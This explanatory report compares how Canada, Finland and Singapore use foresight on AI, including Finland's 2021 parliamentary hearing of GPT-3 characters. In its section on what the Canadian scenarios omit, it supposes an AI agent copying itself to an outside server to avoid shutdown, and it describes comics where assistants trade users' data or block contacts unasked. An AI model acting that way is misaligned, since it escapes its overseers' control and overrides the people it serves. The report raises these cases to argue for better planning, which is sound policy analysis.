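| Wired for connection | People rely on AI agents for advice, friendship and even love | Companies gain influence through companions that users trust more than their families |
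| Algorithms in the shadows | Institutions have rushed to deploy unreliable AI, and people harmed by it can't find out who is responsible | Disputes over AI decisions tie up the courts |
| Automation's ripples and riptides | AI changes most jobs without fully automating them, and the gains are uneven | More jobs consist of checking AI's work |

One of the mock documents is a letter dated 14 January 2035 from Trust Me Auto Insurance to a customer in Medicine Hat, Alberta. Between 2025 and 2033, the company used biometric data, travel records and information about social relationships to set premiums. After a class action, it is refunding him $8,634.74, deleting the data and accepting outside audits. (The only other illustration with a 2035 date is a view through smart glasses of a train station in Toronto, where it is 19°C in February. This may be a joke about the climate.)

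The letter is part of "Algorithms in the shadows", and Policy Horizons Canada lists several implications that apply to it. Complaints, litigation and compensation could cancel out the initial savings from AI. Institutions might keep a bad system because they have already paid for it. People might also struggle to claim redress when several algorithms and employees share responsibility for a decision.

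In the scenario, the customer gets his money back without having to do anything, but only after years of overcharging that began in 2025, before the scenario was published. A regulator could check whether anyone examining an insurer today could find out which data had raised a particular person's premium. If not, the regulator could require insurers to keep that record now, which would be useful even if no such lawsuit ever took place.

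Some details of the scenario about work already match events. Policy Horizons Canada notes that if a person must review everything an AI model produces, the model is effectively only as fast as its reviewers. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Human review is probably one reason for the gap, though testing and limited demand for new software could also contribute.

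The four scenarios may not be different futures. All of them could happen at once, and much the same cheap, widespread and often wrong AI would be enough for each. Scenario planners usually vary what they are most uncertain about. One of the biggest uncertainties about AI is how capable it will become, but Policy Horizons barely varies that. A department can't use the scenarios to test a plan against AI that stops improving, or AI that does most office work better than the department's staff.

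### What the Canadian scenarios leave out

None of the four scenarios centers on AI that escapes human control, meaning that people try to stop or correct it and fail. Nor does any center on AI that automates AI research, which could speed up progress because each generation of models would help build the next. None of the first ten insights or the five later ones listed above is about either possibility.

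The closest examples are two comics in which AI assistants do something their users never wanted. In one, a father asks his assistant to find a pizza coupon and learns that evening that it traded his biometric data for the discount. In the other, a student complains about a friend who posts too much, and her phone blocks the friend to protect her mental health. In both, the harm is small and comes to light within hours or weeks, and nothing suggests that the assistants would resist being switched off. A mock news item describes a larger failure, but its million robots freeze after a faulty software update rather than carrying on against orders.

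Both omitted topics were live policy questions by mid-2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. AI development was not yet fully automated. Epoch AI, a research group, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. It reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Foresight centres are meant to write about developments like this, which are incomplete and uncertain but could be enormous.

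Policy Horizons can reasonably answer some of these criticisms. Both reports state that they aren't trying to predict the future, so it would be unfair to fault them because a detail in one story, Canadians taking AI chaperones to bars, hasn't come true. Policy Horizons also describes the work as complementing other federal work on AI. Canada has had an AI Safety Institute since November 2024, and Policy Horizons may have left loss of control to specialists. Most officials deal with benefits, privacy or housing, and a comic about a landlord's faulty screening system is probably more useful to them than a story about a rogue superintelligence.

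But the disclaimer about prediction is a fair defence of a scenario that didn't come true, not of a set of scenarios that omits a plausible and very serious possibility. Policy Horizons could have covered that possibility in just one of its four scenarios, in the same domestic style. For example, a deputy minister might learn that an AI agent running the department's payments has copied itself to an outside server, and that nobody on duty has the authority to shut the payments down. Officials would obviously ask who should have that authority, and they could settle the question this year at almost no cost.

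### Singapore's unpublished scenarios

The main weakness of the Canadian papers is that they go out of date. The Centre's toolkit, Scenario Planning Plus, includes watching for early signs of change, which could help. For example, planners might write a scenario in which AI agents take over much of the work of junior officials, and agree in advance to reopen it when an agent first completes a week of an analyst's work without help. That event would give them a reason to revise the scenario immediately instead of waiting for the next big report.

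People outside government can't tell whether the Centre does this for AI, or how well, because much of its work is unpublished. They also can't check its scenarios for gaps, as they can with the Canadian ones, because that requires the whole set.

Because of the secrecy, outsiders also can't tell when the Centre had an idea. Timing matters a great deal in AI, where a warning about autonomous hacking would have been impressive in 2022 but unremarkable in late 2026. Confidential scenarios can be blunter, though. Policy Horizons is not allowed to comment publicly on the government's policy decisions, so it writes about fictional insurers and landlords. Analysts who write only for ministers and senior officials can name the real programme that would fail in a scenario.

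## Parliamentary hearings, AI-assisted scanning and effects on policy

In April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, members of the Finnish Committee questioned a language model at a meeting. The transcripts are public, so anyone can judge what the members could have learned. The Committee later gave its opinion on the EU's AI law. Singapore had been using software to search for weak signals since the 2000s. It is harder to tell whether the meeting, the opinion or the software changed a decision.

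### Two characters from one model

The model was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. GPT-3 continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word, so the organisers used a service called Project December to help it hold a conversation. Linturi (2021) explained the service to the Committee in *Tekoälyn nykytila ja sovellukset, pääpaino tekstiä tuottavassa ja dialogisessa tekoälyssä*. Someone first writes a description of the scene and the character. Project December sends GPT-3 this description, the user's question and a blank line for the character's answer. For the next question, it sends the description and the whole conversation again, so the description can influence every answer.

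Linturi and Maria Höyssä, the Committee's permanent expert, prepared two characters. Muskie was a technology entrepreneur modelled on Elon Musk, and Saara was an environmental expert modelled on Greta Thunberg but more inclined to support her arguments with facts. Each description included a sample answer. Muskie promoted solar-powered urban farms and more progressive regulation, while Saara called for binding targets on food waste and said Finland could set an example.

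The two organisers rehearsed with both characters, then tested questions that members had sent in, rewording them to suit the model. The meeting took place remotely. According to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future heard AI probably as the first parliamentary committee* (2021), members asked questions aloud and later by chat, staff typed them on a shared screen, and everyone discussed the answers.

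### What members asked and what GPT-3 answered

Some of the members' questions would have been hard for any witness to answer. One member asked whether technology could limit warming to 1.5°C even if politicians did nothing, and another asked how AI could raise Finland's birth rate. The table combines answers from the preparation with the answers on poverty from the meeting.

| Question | Muskie | Saara |
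|---|---|---|
| How can Finland advance the UN's sustainable development goals? | Make devices that run GPT-3 affordable, so that poor countries can teach children cheaply | Educate policymakers, the public and young people |
| How can a country reduce mental health problems affordably? | The problem can't be solved | Provide a basic income and guaranteed housing |
| How can Finland raise its birth rate? | The problem can't be solved | Find a way for people to have both work and a family |
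| How can Finland reduce poverty? | Decentralise power and produce more locally | Create good jobs close to where people live |

The answers were fluent, but some were wrong. Saara claimed that renovating buildings to save energy could create more than 500,000 jobs, "nearly half of the workforce". Finland's workforce is about 2.7 million, and 500,000 jobs would be less than a fifth of that. When the organisers asked Muskie how to store summer sunshine for the Finnish winter, the answer turned into muddled praise of Elon Musk. At the meeting, Muskie claimed to run a startup in Russia, which was not in the character's description.

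A more plausible answer from Saara may have been riskier, because members could easily spot the nonsense about Musk but would have found it harder to spot an invented reference to a respected institution. It described Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, as seeing a great opportunity to build a Nordic talent hub outside the largest cities. Parliament then reported in its press release that GPT-3 had highlighted Finland's opportunities in regional talent hubs. Neither the press release nor Linturi's account mentions anyone checking whether Sitra had ever held this view.

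People also made the answers more coherent when they summarised them, so a member who read only a summary could have thought the model more coherent than it was. Linturi reported that Muskie had proposed immigration as a response to Finland's ageing population. In the transcript, Muskie's answer mentions immigration only as a question, followed immediately by a statement that it is problematic.

### What a legislature can learn from this

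The members saw firsthand that a machine could produce passable policy arguments in seconds, and that a few sentences of instructions could change the political slant of those arguments. Few politicians anywhere had seen this in early 2021. The hearing cost little, and the organisers published the full conversations, which is more useful than a demonstration with no record.

But the Committee for the Future (2022) went too far when it wrote, in the foreword to its book on AI, that the answers "depend entirely on the values" programmed into the model. The two characters had very different values, yet neither could suggest a convincing way to raise the birth rate. Linturi also wanted to show that the framing of a question influences GPT-3 more than any bias in its training data. The experiment couldn't show this, because both characters used the same model and therefore the same training data.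 He would have needed to give the same two descriptions to models trained on different texts.

The transcripts show how strongly the description shaped the answers. In rehearsal, Saara used the sentence "Finland can show the way" in three answers in a row. The sentence comes word for word from the organisers' sample answer, so an official could have mistaken the organisers' own words for an outside opinion about Finland's role.

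A session like this can't replace a human hearing, because a human expert has a reputation to lose, can produce the evidence behind a claim, and may know something that nobody has written down. Linturi proposed only that staff question several AI characters before the human experts arrive, use the answers to broaden their questions, and look for anything a specialist might overlook. Staff would treat every factual claim as unverified. This seems sensible, and today's much better models make it more useful, as long as nobody mistakes agreement between two characters for independent confirmation.

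### The Committee's later work on AI

The hearing was part of the Committee's preparation for an opinion on the EU's foresight work. In the Committee for the Future's *Statement of the Committee TuVL 3/2021 vp* (2021), members listed five ways in which experts thought AI could help:

- find weak signals in large collections of text, such as patent databases
- sort and group the observations that people or machines have collected
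- condense experts' numerical judgements about many possible futures into a few scenarios
- monitor agreed signs that a particular scenario is arriving
- suggest unexpected connections that prompt people to imagine more varied futures

The Committee asked the EU to fund a broad programme to develop such methods. It also commissioned *AI solutions now and in the future* (Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues, 2022), an overview of AI for politicians and the public. Nineteen researchers contributed chapters, and Linturi added his account of the hearing. The Committee used this work before the book came out. Its opinion on the proposed EU AI Act and four other digital policy files, *Valiokunnan lausunto TuVL 9/2021 vp* (Committee for the Future, 2021), lists all 19 researchers as written witnesses.

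In its main messages, which it repeated and expanded in the book's foreword, the Committee for the Future favoured opportunity over caution. Members warned that AI is hard, if not impossible, to define, and that a law based on a poor definition would become outdated. They cited genetic engineering, where officials had to apply definitions from the early 1990s to gene editing, a technique that didn't exist when the law was passed. They wanted lawmakers to assess a technology's benefits alongside its risks. But they also feared a society full of carelessly designed AI systems that their users didn't understand.

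The book's warning about definitions was a good one, but it was less successful on the technology. In its opening chapter, Heikki Ailisto and Petri Myllymäki argued that increasing a neural network's parameters to hundreds of billions does not lead directly to more general AI. They expected AI to remain narrow far into the future. As of December 2026, a single general-purpose model can write software, prove theorems and interpret images, and larger models were an important part of achieving this. The transcripts at the back of the book already contained some evidence against the chapter, since they show one model moving from solar panels to forestry to mental health without retraining. The model handled these subjects badly, which may be why the researchers didn't give this evidence much weight.

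The Committee kept experimenting with AI. At a 2022 summit of parliamentary committees for the future, Linturi presented a speech written by GPT-3 and delivered by an AI-generated talking head (Linturi, 2022, *Introduction and remarks on the AI demonstration*). In February 2025 the Committee invited an expert from VTT, Finland's state-owned research centre, to speak about AI in foresight (Suominen, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Foresight*). In 2021 the Committee had planned to commission a report prepared entirely by AI, but its technology studies of 2025 and 2026 were more cautious and used AI to assist named human authors.

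### Scanning by software in Singapore

Singapore's Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme (RAHS) is much older. The National Security Coordination Secretariat launched it in 2004 to develop methods and software for strategic foresight, according to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Conversations for the Future*, a history from about 2017. A podcast listing on Fountain describes its scope as ranging from terrorism and financial instability to climate change and broken supply chains.

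The Glass Room's *The Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS)* traces the programme to consultations with John Poindexter, a former US national security adviser. After the attacks of September 2001, Poindexter had designed Total Information Awareness, a controversial system meant to search huge amounts of data for signs of terrorism.

The software can take in information from almost any source. It helps analysts search the material for clues and model how events might develop, and they can then share the resulting scenarios across government. *The Social Laboratory*, a magazine article reposted by The Living Library, stresses that RAHS doesn't think; people still decide whether a cluster of reports means anything.

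University students were among the early users. SMU's *Risk assessment and horizon scanning programme collaborates 3 universities* (2008) lists projects on the supply chain for farm commodities, global food security and the Asian financial crisis, which had happened a decade earlier. The students already knew which evidence about that crisis mattered, so software that helps people organise such evidence may still be of little help in spotting the next crisis.

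The programme got its own office in 2012 and began producing analysis as well as tools. The Centre for Strategic Futures calls this office its sister unit. In 2016 the programme worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on an online competition, open to people from any country, to collect ideas about how global trends could affect Singapore's plans for digital technology.

It is unclear whether RAHS now uses language models. The Centre's history predates models that can read and summarise documents well. Such a model could do much of the first reading, in many languages, and leave analysts more time for interpretation.

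### Wider coverage and familiar themes

Suppose, for illustration, that a scanning team receives 10,000 reports a day, ten of them important. If it can read only 200, chosen at random, it will find an important one every five days on average. If a language model instead flags nine of the ten important reports and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the team will have about 209 to read each day. It will find 45 times as many important reports for almost the same effort.

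A model trained on past text is likely to recognise dangers that resemble those people have already written about. The report it misses may therefore be the only one about something new, which is what scanning is mainly meant to find.

Singapore's food agency had a similar experience without a language model. It created a scanning unit in 2010 after melamine, an industrial chemical, turned up in milk powder and pet food in China. According to the Centre, nobody had expected to find such a chemical in food. A model that ranked reports by their resemblance to earlier food scares would probably have prioritized those about bacteria and pesticides, and classified an early report of sick pets as veterinary news.

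Finland's Committee for the Future was more hopeful. In its 2021 statement, it reasoned that AI can surprise people with how it combines things because it doesn't understand the text it produces. That's possible, but Saara's advice at the hearing and in rehearsal (better education, less waste, good local jobs) was very familiar. Getting surprising ideas probably takes deliberate effort, such as asking for many unlikely explanations and having people discard most of them.

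A team could also read a random sample of the reports that the model rejected. In the example, reading 200 a day would double the workload and turn up roughly seven missed signals a year. That is far too few to make up for the model's misses, but the team would start to learn what kinds of signals the model overlooks.

### Evidence of influence on AI policy

A citation shows only that someone knew about a piece of foresight work. To show that the work changed a decision, a researcher would need to know what officials intended beforehand, what they did afterwards and why they changed course. Foresight bodies rarely report all of this, and they have an interest in looking useful.

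The EU AI Act is a good test of the Finnish Committee for the Future's influence on policy. Parliament's Grand Committee, which handles EU affairs, advised the Government on the negotiations in September 2023. *Valiokunnan lausunto SuVL 3/2023 vp* (Parliament of Finland, 2023) lists the Committee for the Future's 2021 opinion among those the Grand Committee had received, but never refers to it in the reasoning. It does cite the committees for constitutional law, transport and communications, administration, and education and culture. All four had sent new opinions in 2023, whereas the only one listed from the Committee for the Future predated ChatGPT.

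The rules for general-purpose AI were one of the main unsettled issues, and the Grand Committee noted that general-purpose services such as ChatGPT had appeared since the original proposal. It also wrote that it had too little time to take a full position. Early study is supposed to help with rushed decisions like this one. The Committee for the Future had put questions to a general-purpose model more than two years earlier, so this looks like a missed opportunity.

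The Committee for the Future may still have had some influence. Both committees wanted rules that would encourage safe AI rather than obstruct it. But the Grand Committee cited its own earlier opinion for this, and the Government also wanted EU rules that would enable AI, so the idea could have come from several places. Three of the 25 members who took part in the Grand Committee's decision had also sat on the Committee for the Future in 2021, and they may well have used what they learned there without citing it.

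Some Finnish committees have stronger ways to get lawmakers' attention. When Parliament considered a bill on the supervision of certain AI systems in 2025, the Constitutional Law Committee objected in its opinion to the bill's rules on financial penalties. The bill could pass as an ordinary law only if Parliament took the objections into account (Parliament of Finland, *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 18/2025 vp*, 2025).

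In 2021, experts discussed giving the Committee for the Future a comparable role, so that others would have to ask for its position on matters with a large effect on Finland's future. The committee agreed that a more formal role would make its work more useful, and noted that it often works without being asked. The change would probably help, but "affects the future" is a much vaguer test than "conflicts with the constitution", and a committee with two officials would struggle to answer every request.

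In 2020, the Committee commissioned a study of whether foresight reports had anticipated events such as pandemics and large data breaches. Many had, but the warnings didn't reach the people who could have used them, or didn't lead to action. The Committee concluded that Finland's difficulty is in using foresight rather than producing it.

This may be a little harsh on the decision makers. Foresight reports list so many risks that some will always come true, and no government could have prepared for all of them.

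The public evidence for Singapore comes largely from the Centre for Strategic Futures' own account of its history. The Centre writes that its move into the Strategy Group created opportunities to turn futures work into insights for policy, which is a claim about access rather than results. It also describes a game in which officials played through three futures of work, and reports that the game made clear the need to adapt current policies. The manpower ministry built the game to encourage people to rethink those policies, but the Centre doesn't name any that changed.

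The transport ministry's futures unit can influence decisions more directly. It studies self-driving vehicles and drones, helps to run trials, and serves as the secretariat of the national committees on both technologies, where it is responsible for leading policy and strategy. Its staff both explore the future of these technologies and draft the policy on them, so they are very likely to affect the result. But the unit is part of a ministry, so its influence is weak evidence about the Centre's influence.

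The Centre's influence is especially hard to judge because its advice is confidential. It aims to nudge policy teams into questioning their assumptions. When this works, a team may come to regard the idea as its own, and the Centre won't be credited in the published policy. The public also won't hear about advice that teams ignore. Policy Horizons' influence is hard to judge too, though less so, because it measures only the demand for its work.

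Singapore could release old scanning papers after, say, ten years, with a note of which agency received each paper and what the agency did next. This would make the papers' effect on policy easier to judge without exposing current advice.
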